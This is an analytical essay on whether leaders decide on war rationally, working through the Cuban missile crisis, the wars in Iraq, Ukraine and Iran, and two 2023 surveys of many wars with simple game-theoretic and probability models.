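Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October and gathered a group of advisers known as ExComm. In recordings from that day, he said that the United States was certainly going to destroy the missiles. He also said that Khrushchev's move was as dangerous as if the United States had suddenly put missiles in Turkey, and Bundy reminded him that it had. Kennedy saw the Soviet missiles as a provocation and had overlooked the American missiles that helped to bring about their deployment.

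Kennedy had nearly a week to think before he had to act in public. Many of his advisers wanted to attack, but nobody could promise that bombing would destroy every missile. If an air strike had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 24 launchers, and these chances were independent, the chance of destroying them all would be only 8 per cent. A naval blockade would not remove the missiles already in Cuba, but it gave Khrushchev time to back down and left Kennedy free to bomb later. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. His change of mind is good evidence that deliberation can change a leader's first, more dangerous preference.

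Kennedy was also cautious partly because he did not know how unready the missiles were. The first launchers became operational only on 20 October, and the nuclear warheads were 70 to 300 miles from the missile regiments. Soviet troops would at first have needed 14 to 24 hours to bring the warheads to the launchers. Radchenko and Zubok argue that the hawks would have had a stronger case for an attack if they had known this. An attack would probably have disabled the missiles, but it could also have started a wider war, so better information might have made war more likely.

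### The retreat and the secret trade

The Presidium met on the night of 22 October, before Kennedy's speech. In the notes, the *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), Khrushchev explains that he had wanted to "intimidate and restrain" the United States, not start a war. He considered letting his troops use tactical (short-range battlefield) nuclear weapons against an American landing. The meeting ended with an order not to use any nuclear weapon without Moscow's permission, and he recalled most of the ships that had not yet reached Cuba. A summary of Fursenko in *Night session of the presidium of the Central Committee, 22-23 October 1962* gives the deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, much of the credit for calming Khrushchev. If that is right, the outcome depended heavily on one adviser.

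By 25 October Khrushchev was ready to remove the missiles if Kennedy promised not to attack Cuba. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's notes, he reasons that "if we fire, they will also fire", and that the Soviet Union could strike the United States from Soviet territory anyway. Rationalists expect this kind of calculation. Two days later he also asked for the removal of American bases in Turkey and Pakistan.

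ExComm now had two Soviet offers and was unsure which to treat as real. On the recordings of 27 October, Kennedy argued that most people would consider a trade of missiles in Cuba for missiles in Turkey fair. Several advisers feared it would look like abandoning an ally under threat. That evening Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In Dobrynin's cable, quoted in Awesome Stories' *The Secret Deal*, Robert Kennedy says the missiles could leave Turkey in four to five months, but that the president could say nothing about it in public. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would dismantle the missiles in Cuba.

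Secrecy made the bargain easier for Kennedy to accept. Suppose he valued ending the crisis at 20 points, would lose 5 by giving up the missiles in Turkey, and would lose another 30 if he appeared to give in to blackmail. He should then accept the trade in secret but refuse it in public. He seems to have cared a great deal about keeping it secret. When Khrushchev sent a letter that mentioned the arrangement, Robert Kennedy returned the letter, as Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*.

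The trade may have influenced how Khrushchev defended his decision more than the decision itself. In the Presidium's notes for 28 October, his agreement to dismantle the missiles comes before the discussion of Dobrynin's report. But the notes are brief, and Radchenko and Zubok think the American promise mattered to him because it let him present a retreat as an exchange.

Secrecy also misled people who tried to learn from the crisis. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, said that the two sides had been eyeball to eyeball and "the other fellow just blinked". The National Security Archive (2024) concludes that both sides blinked. The Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022) describes a Pentagon study that drew the wrong conclusions because the people who wrote it did not know about the trade. An official who believed that threats alone had worked would have been too willing to rely on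 them in the next crisis.

### Allison's three models

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the American political scientist Graham Allison explained the crisis in three ways. His rational actor model treats a government as one person who lists the options and chooses the one that best serves a goal. The model explains why the Soviets sent missiles, which Allison thought was mainly an attempt to improve the nuclear balance, and why the Americans found a blockade attractive, since it put pressure on Khrushchev without killing anyone. But the model doesn't easily explain why a government whose plan depended on secrecy left the missiles in plain view.

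In Allison's organisational process model, a government is a set of organisations that follow routines. In this account, Soviet units built the missile sites in their usual pattern and failed to hide them because they had never had to. In the governmental politics model, policy results from bargaining between officials with different aims and unequal power. This model explains how the blockade won support among advisers who disagreed about bombing, which a model with a single decision-maker cannot do.

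The newer Soviet evidence counts against Allison's explanation that blind routine left the missiles exposed. Radchenko and Zubok found that the officers in Cuba knew they had to hide the missiles, but the camouflage nets they used were coloured for Russian forests and stood out in the dry Cuban landscape. The main problem was that officials in Moscow would not question a plan their superiors had approved. This is closer to a failure of power and politics than of routine, although the general staff's insistence on its original directive was also a bureaucratic habit.

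### Was the rational model too simple?

In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) argue that Allison's rational actor model was too easy to criticize. It mostly explains a decision by one main goal, but a rational leader can have several. Missiles may not have been the best way to defend Cuba, but Khrushchev might not have sent them if they had clearly made Cuba less safe. The model also treats each decision as a one-time choice, though Kennedy worried about how his response would affect America's reputation for years. And it leaves out uncertainty, even though ExComm argued at length about why Khrushchev had sent the missiles.

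Their most serious complaint is that the model has no opponent who reasons. They illustrate this with the game of chicken, in which each side can concede or be aggressive. If both concede, each gets 0. If only one is aggressive, it gets 8 and the other gets −3. If both are aggressive, each gets −10. Each side therefore does best by doing the opposite of what it expects the other to do. The game has two equilibria in which one side is aggressive and the other concedes. In a third, each side is aggressive with a probability of 53 per cent, so both are aggressive 28 per cent of the time. Rational governments can end up in any of the four outcomes.

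Bendor and Hammond also model the discovery of the missiles. A close inspection of Cuba is worth 1 to the United States if there are missiles and −1 if there are none. A casual inspection is worth −1 if there are missiles and 2 if there are none. The Soviet Union wants to send missiles only if the inspection will be casual. If either side were predictable, the other could exploit it, so in equilibrium both must choose at random. With these numbers, the Soviet Union sends missiles 60 per cent of the time, which makes the two kinds of inspection equally good on average for the United States. Being caught would therefore not prove that Khrushchev had reasoned badly.

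These games fill a gap in Allison's analysis, and Bendor and Hammond acknowledge that some of the mathematics needed did not exist when he wrote. But a model that allows any outcome in the game of chicken is hard to refute. It also doesn't fit the records of Khrushchev's decision. He thought the missiles were well hidden, although his officers knew they weren't, so he did not knowingly accept a fair chance of being caught.

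### Events that no leader chose

Kennedy's blockade fits Schelling's theory of brinkmanship, because any encounter between American and Soviet vessels might have started a war that neither leader had ordered. Kennedy put the odds of war at "between one out of three and even", according to *Plokhy's New Cuban Missile Crisis Book Offers Glimpse Into the Minds* (Belfer Center). But a leader can use risk as a tool only if he has some idea of how large it is, and three events on 27 October suggest that neither leader did.

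That morning, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without orders from Moscow, killing its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier favoured bombing an anti-aircraft site if this happened. Kennedy held back, though his brother told Dobrynin that evening that the military was demanding to return fire. The Soviet defence minister described the incident to Khrushchev as a measure to protect the bases and gave no sign that he saw how it could have led to a world war.

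Later in the day, another U-2 was collecting air samples in the Arctic to check for radiation when it got lost and flew into Soviet airspace. American fighters armed with nuclear missiles took off to protect it. When Kennedy heard, he complained that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word" (Evans and Blanton, 2022, *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*). Allison's organisational model explains this flight well, because the air force had a routine for collecting samples and nobody stopped it for the crisis.

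The Soviet submarine B-59 carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force it to the surface, and its crew could not tell whether war had begun. Cummings, in *'People, ideas, machines' II*, writes that a commander ordered the crew to fire and that another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, prevented it by refusing. The best-known account from someone on board, given decades later by Vadim Orlov, is less definite. He recalled that the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, then calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and another officer. It is not known how close they came to firing it.

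Both governments knew that a U-2 had been shot down over Cuba, which gave both leaders a reason to settle quickly. Neither leader knew what was happening aboard the Soviet submarine B-59, so it added danger without giving them a reason to compromise. If a confrontation creates a 5 per cent risk that leaders can see and an independent 5 per cent risk that they can't, they will bargain as if the risk were 5 per cent when it is almost 10. According to the New Republic, Kennedy's advisers learned only some forty years later how close the world had come to nuclear war.

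Historians still disagree about how dangerous the crisis was. According to The American Scholar, Theodore Voorhees thinks there was never much risk of nuclear war, while Serhii Plokhy thinks there was. Plokhy's evidence includes the claim that officers in Cuba had authority to launch tactical nuclear weapons, as Cockburn (2021) describes in *Defensive, Not Aggressive*, but Radchenko and Zubok doubt this. Voorhees's view fits the two leaders' intentions, since Khrushchev was looking for a way out before any of the three events. But there was still a risk from B-59, where a few exhausted officers would have made the decision.

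### What do decades without nuclear war show?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Many people take this as proof that deterrence works because leaders are rational. But suppose the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year. The probability of getting through all 77 years would be

0.99^77 ≈ 0.46.

If the risk of nuclear war were about 1 per cent a year, the world would be almost as likely as not to have avoided one for as long as it has. Yet at the same risk, the chance of at least one nuclear war over the next hundred years would be about 63 per cent.

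The risk was probably below 5 per cent a year, because at that level the chance of 77 peaceful years would be only about 2 per cent. But it is hard to tell from the record whether the risk was 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent a year, since the chance of 77 peaceful years would be about 46 per cent at the higher level and 93 per cent at the lower. Someone who began by thinking these two levels equally likely should now put about 67 per cent on the lower one, which is weak support for a claim on which so many lives depend.

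Most of the danger probably came in a few crises, so there is even less evidence to learn from. Five crises that each had a 15 per cent chance of nuclear war would all end peacefully 44 per cent of the time, and we could learn little about the next one from the quiet years between them. The risk has also changed. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* points out that the United States and Russia now have much better safeguards than in 1962. McDermott sees dangers growing elsewhere, as more states acquire nuclear weapons and the memory of Hiroshima fades. Safeguards can also fail, as in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported an American attack and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

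Even a much longer peace would not show that leaders had reasoned well, because frightened leaders who overestimated the danger would also avoid war. Cummings, drawing on the strategist Keith Payne, objects that Western thinking about deterrence became circular, because it held that a rational leader would be deterred and called any leader who was not deterred irrational. Fidel Castro is a hard case for such a theory. On 27 October he urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba, though he later denied doing so. Khrushchev privately wondered whether this was madness, but Castro may have valued the socialist cause above his country's survival. Castro could not order a strike himself, because Khrushchev had insisted in May that the missiles stay under Soviet command.

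## What do the wars in Iraq, Ukraine and Iran show?

In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Unlike Kennedy and Khrushchev, the leaders who started these wars did not face a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so fear restrained them less. All three wars lasted far longer than the attackers seem to have expected.

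### Iraq: attacking on suspicion

In Powell's model of preventive war, both sides know how fast power is shifting. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from a state's own decision to arm, which it may be able to hide. The threat of a preventive attack would deter the state from arming if its rival could see the programme. But a state that can hide its programme may hope to finish a weapon in secret, and its rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

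Suppose an Iraqi nuclear weapon would do the United States 100 units of harm, and a war that was certain to prevent it would do 20. The United States should attack if it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above 20 per cent. A president who correctly put the chance at 30 per cent would be right to invade, even though there would be no programme in seven out of ten such cases.

If Iraq never armed, the United States would have no reason to attack, and Iraq could then arm safely. In equilibrium, Iraq arms 20 per cent of the time, which leaves the United States indifferent between attacking and waiting. If the United States has no other information, 80 per cent of its preventive wars will be against an Iraq that isn't arming. If war did 40 units of harm to the United States instead of 20, the figure would be 60 per cent. Even when both sides are rational, a preventive war is more likely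 to be a mistake when the attacker expects less harm from it.

The failure to find weapons therefore does not show that the decision was irrational. In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), Debs and Monteiro reject the common view that misperception and other irrational behaviour caused the war.

The political scientist David Lake disagrees. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), he argues that private information was not an important obstacle to a deal, and that leaders in Washington and Baghdad misread each other because they had deluded themselves. He also faults bargaining theory for ignoring domestic interest groups and the cost of governing a country after defeating it. In a reply on The Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, he objected that a rational model can predict a preventive war without being the right explanation of the Iraq War.

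The weapons inspections partly test whether the decision to invade Iraq was rational. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no banned stockpiles by the time of the invasion. If American leaders had first put the chance of a secret programme at 60 per cent, and the inspectors had a 70 per cent chance of finding one if it existed, the leaders' estimate should have fallen to about 31 per cent when the inspectors found nothing. That was still high enough to justify a war with losses of 20, but not one with losses of 50. Whether the invasion fits the rational model therefore depends heavily on the losses American leaders expected.

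### Why Saddam kept the world guessing

If Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction, he had an obvious interest in proving it. Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that he failed to see that the United States was committed to war, despite its repeated signals.

But Saddam had reasons to be evasive. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about showing Iran his weakness than about how the United States would react. He had also seen the United States act with restraint. A second author at The Duck of Minerva notes that Iraq repeatedly broke the terms that ended the 1991 Gulf War and suffered only occasional air strikes. In 1998, after Iraq obstructed inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days.

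Suppose revealing his weakness would have done Saddam 30 units of harm and an American invasion 100. Ambiguity was then the better choice as long as it raised the chance of invasion by less than 30 percentage points. It was reasonable to believe the increase was that small in 2000, but much less so in early 2003, when a large American army was assembling in Kuwait. Saddam told his interrogator that he had expected another bombing campaign like the one in 1998. Jervis described this kind of reasoning from a vivid precedent.

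Saddam did change course, but too late. He readmitted the inspectors, and in December 2002 his government declared, correctly, that it had no weapons of mass destruction. The Bush administration dismissed the declaration because Iraq would have said the same if it were hiding weapons. Lake may be right about Saddam's failure to see the invasion coming, but the administration's disbelief looks much like Fearon's problem of private information.

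American intelligence made a similar mistake for a different reason. In her 2023 exchange with Mearsheimer and Rosato, Yarhi-Milo criticises Bush's advisers for not considering other explanations of Saddam's refusal to cooperate. She also quotes Jervis's finding that the analysts, though they reached the wrong answer, did try to see the world as Saddam saw it and concluded that he had strong incentives to get weapons of mass destruction.

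### No plan for the day after

The preparations for the occupation are better evidence of bias. In February 2003 the army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told the Senate that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, called such estimates "wildly off the mark". The Pentagon set up its office for post-war Iraq only two months before the invasion. According to Hafner-Burton and colleagues, officials believed that Iraqis would greet the Americans as liberators and that democracy would flourish by itself.

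Mearsheimer and Rosato count the decision to invade Iraq among the few they consider irrational. The Bush administration relied on the domino theory and on the theory that outsiders can impose democracy by force, and Mearsheimer and Rosato consider both to have been discredited before 2003. They also argue that Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld refused to discuss seriously what would happen after Baghdad fell. Yarhi-Milo replies that the administration had a clear theory, which was that only a preventive war could keep Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. She adds that its members debated the plans, including how many troops to send, but thinks the debate may have reinforced their biases instead of correcting them.

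Debs and Monteiro's model doesn't easily explain this part. Washington Monthly asks how attacking a few nuclear facilities could have been too costly if invading Iraq and occupying it for almost a decade was not. One answer is that the Americans didn't know where any facilities were, so only an invasion could settle the matter. But the article points out that the administration meant to occupy and democratise Iraq from the outset, and the nuclear threat alone doesn't explain that.

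Rational choice can explain why Bush invaded Iraq and Clinton did not, because the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave any president more reason to fear hidden weapons. Nor does the mistaken belief that Iraq had banned weapons require a special bias, since many foreign intelligence services suspected the same. It is harder to explain rationally why officials ignored the warning about the occupation from the head of the American army. Taking it seriously would have weakened the case for a war the administration wanted.

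### Ukraine: why fight, and how to win

Mearsheimer and Rosato's argument that Putin was rational depends on his belief that a Ukraine allied with the West would threaten Russia. As evidence of that belief, their exchange with Yarhi-Milo cites a 2008 message in which William Burns, then the American ambassador in Moscow, called Ukraine's entry into NATO "the brightest of all redlines for the Russian elite (not just Putin)". If Burns was right, Putin held this fear long before the invasion, and others in the Russian elite shared it, so it did not come from his personality alone.

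Yarhi-Milo wrote that Putin had an "emotional fixation" with controlling Ukraine, and that he may have taken the risk of invading because he felt he was losing. Mearsheimer and Rosato answer that she has no evidence for either claim. They are largely right, because no record of Putin's private reasoning has been made public. In July 2021 he published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians are one people, which shows how much Ukraine mattered to him, but not that he reasoned badly about it.

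They also dispute her claim that dissenting ministers and officers lost their posts, went into exile or disappeared before the war, replying that Putin did not fire a single minister or top general. This is weak evidence that his officials could speak freely, since a leader has no need to fire people who never object. At the televised Security Council meeting, Putin publicly rebuked his foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, for hesitating. The council was formally deciding only whether to recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine, so its members' agreement does not show that Putin had consulted them all about a full invasion.

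A belief that Ukraine was becoming a threat might explain why Putin wanted to act, but not why he thought an invasion would work. In *Attacking Iran Was Irrational*, Mearsheimer (2026) writes that a leader considering an attack needs a "theory of victory", a causal story of how the offensive will produce the desired result. The same test should apply to Putin's decision.

Suppose Putin valued a quick Ukrainian surrender at 100, a long war at −150, and Ukraine's continued drift towards the West at −20. Invading would then have been rational only if he thought the chance of a quick surrender was above 52 per cent. If he valued the drift at −60, the threshold would fall to 36 per cent. A greater threat can make a riskier war rational, but a leader still has to estimate the chance of winning it.

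### What is documented about Russia's plan

Russia's actions in its invasion of Ukraine suggest that Moscow expected the Ukrainian government to fall or give in quickly. Russia massed at most about 190,000 troops, by American estimates. On the first day, airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport outside Kyiv while armoured columns drove towards the capital from Belarus. Two days later, the state news agency RIA Novosti published an article celebrating Ukraine's return to Russia, then withdrew it. Russian forces left the Kyiv region by early April, but Putin did not call up reservists until September. James Lindsay, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Questions Should Leaders Ask Before Going to War?*, writes that Putin expected the invasion to last only days.

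Russia invaded Ukraine with fewer than five soldiers for every thousand Ukrainians. The United States had about six for every thousand Iraqis in 2003, which Shinseki considered far too few. Mearsheimer has argued that such a small Russian force shows Putin meant to coerce Ukraine into a deal, not to conquer it. But a small force also fits a plan to take over a country that Moscow expected to collapse. Both plans required Ukraine to give way quickly.

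Much else is conjecture. Putin spent much of the pandemic in strict isolation, but nobody has shown that this changed his judgement. It is also not publicly known how likely he thought he was to succeed, or exactly what his intelligence services told him about Ukrainian resistance.

American officials had also expected Russia to win quickly. When an attacker's opponents make the same mistake, as they did about Soviet strength in 1941, it is weak evidence of wishful thinking. But Putin could have found a better estimate in a Russian military newspaper, where the retired colonel Mikhail Khodaryonok warned three weeks before the invasion that Ukrainians would fight and that Russia would not win quickly. Putin's worst error may have been to start the war without the troops for a long one, which experienced Russians were predicting.

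### Iran: the decision of 28 February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, after a large American military build-up during negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. The Americans called the attack Operation Epic Fury. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him.

Chatham House's *Trump asked questions of Iran when he did not know the answers* (2026) lists President Trump's objectives as destroying Iran's navy and missile industry, neutralising its allied armed groups, and preventing it from obtaining a nuclear weapon. Trump also hoped the regime would fall and called on Iran's citizens to overthrow it. He first forecast a war of four to five weeks, according to Arab News' *After six months of Iran war, US goals have shifted* (2026).

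Much less is public about the advice Trump received. New Lines Magazine's *Target Trump* (2026), summarising an earlier account, says that many of his closest advisers and cabinet members opposed the war, and that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained its grave risks. Other officials were more confident. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, dismissed fears about oil supplies because prices had barely moved during Israel's twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025.

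Iran fired missiles and drones at all six Arab states of the Gulf on the first day, then closed the Strait of Hormuz to its adversaries. The strait normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April. When direct talks in Islamabad failed that month, the United States began to blockade Iranian ports, as The Times of Israel's *‘Break the blockade’* reports. A memorandum signed in June soon collapsed over control of the strait, and American air strikes had resumed by July, according to RFE/RL's *Trumps Says Strikes On Iran To Continue*.

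The war was still going on in early December. Al-Monitor's *Iranian president says Iran is ready for dialogue with US* (2026), a Reuters dispatch of 4 December, reports that mediation had largely stalled. That day Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Trump maintained that he did not need a deal because the blockade was working. The blockade had turned back or redirected 163 vessels, but attacks on ships continued and oil cost over 30 per cent more than before the war.

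### The case for attacking Iran

Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, defended the decision on 20 November, in remarks reported in JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026). Vance argued that Iran would use a nuclear weapon as leverage, or might kill hundreds of thousands of people with it. Trump said he would make the same decision again, because the United States could not allow Iran to have such a weapon. He also said he had expected oil to reach $300 a barrel. If that is true, he went to war expecting oil prices to rise higher than they did.

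Debs and Monteiro's model gives the strongest version of this defence. Suppose an Iranian nuclear weapon would do the United States 1,000 units of harm, and war would cut the chance of one from 15 to 5 per cent. War would then prevent 100 units of expected harm. If a short war does 30 units of harm and a long one 150, attacking makes sense as long as the chance of a long war is below about 58 per cent. A leader could therefore rationally attack even while thinking it more likely than not that the war would still be going on a year later.

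Trump also had some reason to think Iran was weak. Ewers and Tabatabai (2026) acknowledge in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* that American experts had overestimated what Iran's allies would do in a war. Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah in Lebanon and Hamas in Gaza, and the Houthis in Yemen fired their first shots only a month into the fighting. Iran's response had also been muted in 2020, when Trump ordered the killing of its general Qasem Soleimani. If waiting would have let Iran rebuild its forces and alliances, early 2026 was a good time to strike.

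The defence is weakest on how much the war reduced the chance of a bomb. If the war cut that chance only from 15 to 10 per cent, Trump should have attacked only if he thought a long war was less than about 17 per cent likely. The June memorandum left Iran's stock of enriched uranium to later talks, and Iran has refused to let inspectors into damaged sites until the war ends. Ewers and Tabatabai think the attack has strengthened the regime's more radical members, who may want a nuclear weapon more than Khamenei did.

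### Mearsheimer's verdict

Mearsheimer called the attack irrational in April 2026, six weeks after it began. He argued that Trump had assumed air power alone could bring down the Iranian regime and produce a new one that would surrender to American and Israeli demands. Scholars of air power widely agree that bombing alone is extremely unlikely to do this. Trump therefore had no credible theory of victory by the standard that Mearsheimer and Rosato had set out.

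Ewers and Tabatabai give this some support. American analysts had long expected Iran's regime to survive the loss of its leaders, because it had built overlapping military and religious institutions to keep power. They would have told any president who asked that killing Khamenei was unlikely to end the Islamic Republic.

But Mearsheimer's verdict depends on what Trump was trying to do. Bombing can sink ships and destroy missile factories, so a president with only those aims would have had a credible theory. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports that Trump has since said he did not care much about regime change. His appeal to Iranians at the start of the war is better evidence of what he wanted then, because he made it before anyone knew whether the regime would fall.

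A low chance of regime change can also add to the case for an attack. Suppose Trump thought the attack worthwhile for its damage to Iran's missiles alone, and saw a 5 per cent chance of a friendlier government as an added benefit. Expected utility theory would count that chance in favour of the attack. Mearsheimer's standard has no obvious place for it, because the only test is whether the theory is credible. His criticism is strong if Trump relied on the regime's collapse to end the war, as Chatham House's account suggests, and weaker if Trump merely hoped for it.

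### Overconfidence, or advice ignored?

In January 2026 an American military intervention in Venezuela produced quick results at little cost. Monica Duffy Toft, a scholar of international security, blames this for much of what followed. She argues in *Overconfidence is the Achilles' heel of leaders* that the administration fell into availability bias, judging the next operation by the most recent one. Iran was a much larger country, and its rulers believed they were fighting for survival. They also had the example of Ukraine, where a weaker army had used cheap drones to inflict heavy losses on a stronger one. A few drone strikes near the Strait of Hormuz persuaded insurers and shipping companies to avoid it.

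Wright's remark about oil prices fits Toft's diagnosis well. He treated the twelve-day war as a guide to a conflict in which Iran had much more reason to close the strait. But Toft also writes that American planners failed to foresee the consequences, and Ewers and Tabatabai contradict her on this. They say that plans for a war with Iran always included the closure of the strait, though most experts expected Iran to close it only as a last resort. They agree with Trump that nobody expected such fast and intense attacks on the Gulf states. Some of the surprise therefore came from Iran's choices, which experts with no stake in the war had also misjudged.

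Lindsay puts more weight on how the decision was made. In his view, the administration never fully vetted the war, decided what it wanted to achieve, or asked how Iran might offset American military superiority. He explains that staff often hesitate to challenge a president, and that stress and groupthink make this worse. He compares the war with earlier ones that American leaders expected to win quickly, from the invasion of Canada in 1812 to Iraq. His list omits the 1991 Gulf War, which the United States and its allies won in about six weeks, so it makes confidence in a quick victory look more foolish than the full record would.

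His account is also hard to reconcile with the report that Caine described the risks and many advisers objected. If that report is accurate, advisers did challenge the president, and he overruled them. A different remedy would then be needed, because recruiting more dissenters helps a leader who hears only agreement but does little for one who has heard the objections and trusts his instincts more.

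New Lines Magazine suggests that Trump had a personal motive for the war with Iran. The Justice Department had charged men over two alleged Iranian plots to kill Trump in 2024, and on 2 March 2026 he said he had got Khamenei before Khamenei got him. During the 2024 campaign he flew on a friend's plane to avoid a possible missile attack, and he spoke far more about the Iranian threat than about the gunman who wounded him in Pennsylvania. His fear had some basis, so it need not have been a bias. But a president who fights partly for his own safety gains something from the war that his citizens do not, as in Jackson and Morelli's model. It is uncertain whether this motive changed his decision, since he also had the reasons he gave in public.

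### Why has the war with Iran lasted?

Overconfidence explains the start of a war better than its continuation. In March, Toft thought that the fighting was already making the two sides' beliefs about their strength converge. If misjudged strength had been the only obstacle to a settlement, the two sides should have been close to one by December.

A commitment problem can explain part of the delay. Iran wants guarantees that the United States and Israel will not attack again. Its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, says they have attacked Iran three times during talks. Trump complains that Iran's leaders agree to a deal and break it the next day. Even if both governments preferred a particular settlement to more fighting, each would have reason to doubt that the other would keep it.

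Both governments may also think that time is on their side. Iranian consumer prices rose by 85.8 per cent in the year to late November, so Trump has grounds to expect the blockade to force concessions. But in The Times of Israel, the analyst Trita Parsi says some Iranian officials think the country is not about to collapse. If Washington sees a 70 per cent chance that Tehran will give in first, and Tehran sees a 50 per cent chance that Washington will, neither has much reason to compromise yet. This is mutual optimism about endurance instead of victory in battle, and months of fighting have so far done little to correct it.

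Domestic politics gives the leaders different incentives. Vance blamed the war for the Republicans' loss of the Senate in November, so it has already hurt Trump politically. In Israel, opponents of the caretaker prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, say that renewed fighting could help him form an emergency government and delay his removal. Netanyahu favours new strikes, but he has long regarded Iran as a grave threat, so his support for them doesn't show how much staying in office matters to him.

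### Judging wars before the archives open

Hindsight may have influenced Lindsay's judgement more than Mearsheimer's. Mearsheimer relied on prewar research on air power, so his criticism would be just as strong if the June memorandum had held. Lindsay called the war a quagmire in its eighth month, and he might have judged the same preparations less harshly if the fighting had ended in June.

Iraq is the best documented of the three wars, because American forces captured Iraqi records and official inquiries examined what the American and British governments had believed. Comparable records for the later wars remain closed in Moscow, Tehran, Jerusalem and Washington. Most of what is public about the advice to Trump comes from people who talked to reporters or wrote after the fighting had begun. Because the war is now unpopular, an adviser who kept quiet in February 2026 has reason to remember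 objecting, and Trump has reason to remember expecting high oil prices. A briefing paper from before 28 February would support Trump's account if it forecast oil at $300 a barrel, and Toft's if it predicted a short war and little change in prices.

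## Why do surveys of many wars reach opposite verdicts?

Famous wars can show how leaders go wrong, but not how often they do. Two books from 2023 addressed that question and reached opposite conclusions. In *How States Think*, Mearsheimer and Rosato conclude that most states are rational most of the time. In *On Wars*, the sociologist Michael Mann concludes that most wars have been irrational in their means, their ends or both.

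### Fourteen decisions by great powers

Mearsheimer and Rosato studied seven grand strategies, meaning long-term plans for a state's security, and seven responses to crises. They judged ten of the fourteen decisions to be rational.

| | Rational | Not rational |
|---|---|---|
| Grand strategy | Germany's policy towards France, Russia and Britain before 1914; Japan's towards the Soviet Union before the Second World War; France's towards Nazi Germany; the American effort to spread democracy and open markets after the Cold War; the expansion of NATO | Germany's naval build-up against Britain before 1914; Britain's refusal in the 1930s to prepare an army for the Continent |
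| Crisis | Germany's decision for war in 1914; Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor; Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union; the American settlement of the Cuban missile crisis; the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia | The Bay of Pigs landing; the invasion of Iraq in 2003 |

Mearsheimer and Rosato call President Clinton's decision to expand NATO rational, although many experts thought it was pointless or dangerous. They argue that officials on both sides relied on credible theories and debated freely before Clinton decided. Some officials were realists, who think states compete for power, and others were liberals, who think shared institutions help states cooperate. By this standard, a decision against expansion would have been just as rational.

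Britain's policy in the 1930s is one of the four failures. In Mearsheimer's exchange with colleagues, he and Rosato argue that the cabinet irrationally gutted the army, leaving it unfit for a war on the Continent. They think this earlier decision explains why Chamberlain gave way to Hitler at Munich in 1938.

Mearsheimer and Rosato chose their ten rational cases because other scholars often cite them as examples of irrationality. If even these decisions were rational, ordinary ones probably were too. This is a sensible way to test a theory, but it can't show how often states are rational. Ten of the fourteen cases is 71 per cent, but that would be a good estimate of the overall rate only if the fourteen were a fair sample of all decisions. All fourteen were made by great powers, and only six were decisions to attack or invade.

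### Wars since ancient Rome

*Wars, Rulers, Rationality* (Mann, 2023) summarises the findings of Mann's book. He used historians' work on long sequences of wars in the Roman Republic, China, Japan, Europe and Latin America, and on American wars since the Civil War. He focuses on wars of aggression, which he divides into raids, interventions to change or support a foreign government, fights over border territory, and conquest.

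Mann asks whether the rulers in each war calculated carefully and had a good chance of winning. He also asks whether the war's benefits justified the deaths, expense and other losses. He gives counts for some regions but no overall total. Under China's Song dynasty, for example, the first emperor tested his enemies' strength before attacking and won his wars. His successors started six offensive wars, winning one, drawing one and losing four.

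In Latin America after independence, states that started wars lost six of them and won two. Another five wars began after both sides provoked each other, and five ended in costly stalemates. All eight rulers who started wars lost office as a result, including those who won. This is strong evidence of misjudgement if those rulers cared mainly about staying in power. Mann thinks later rulers learned from these failures, since wars in the region became rarer.

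He makes exceptions for wars in which a strong state attacks a much weaker one ("sharks" swallowing "minnows", in his terms) and for wars of self-defence with a reasonable chance of success. Some raids were also worthwhile.

### One decision, two tests

Both surveys cover Germany's decision for war in 1914 and the German and Japanese attacks of 1941. Mearsheimer and Rosato call these decisions rational. Mann calls the First World War irrational for everyone except the Americans and the Bolsheviks, and he calls the Axis powers' wars suicidal. The verdicts differ even on the same decisions, so the choice of cases can't fully explain the disagreement.

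Mearsheimer and Rosato judge whether Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union was rational by considering whether he had a credible theory and whether German leaders deliberated freely. They find a credible theory in his aim of removing a rival great power. Few of his generals objected, but a group that agrees from the start can still meet the second criterion if nobody silenced its members.

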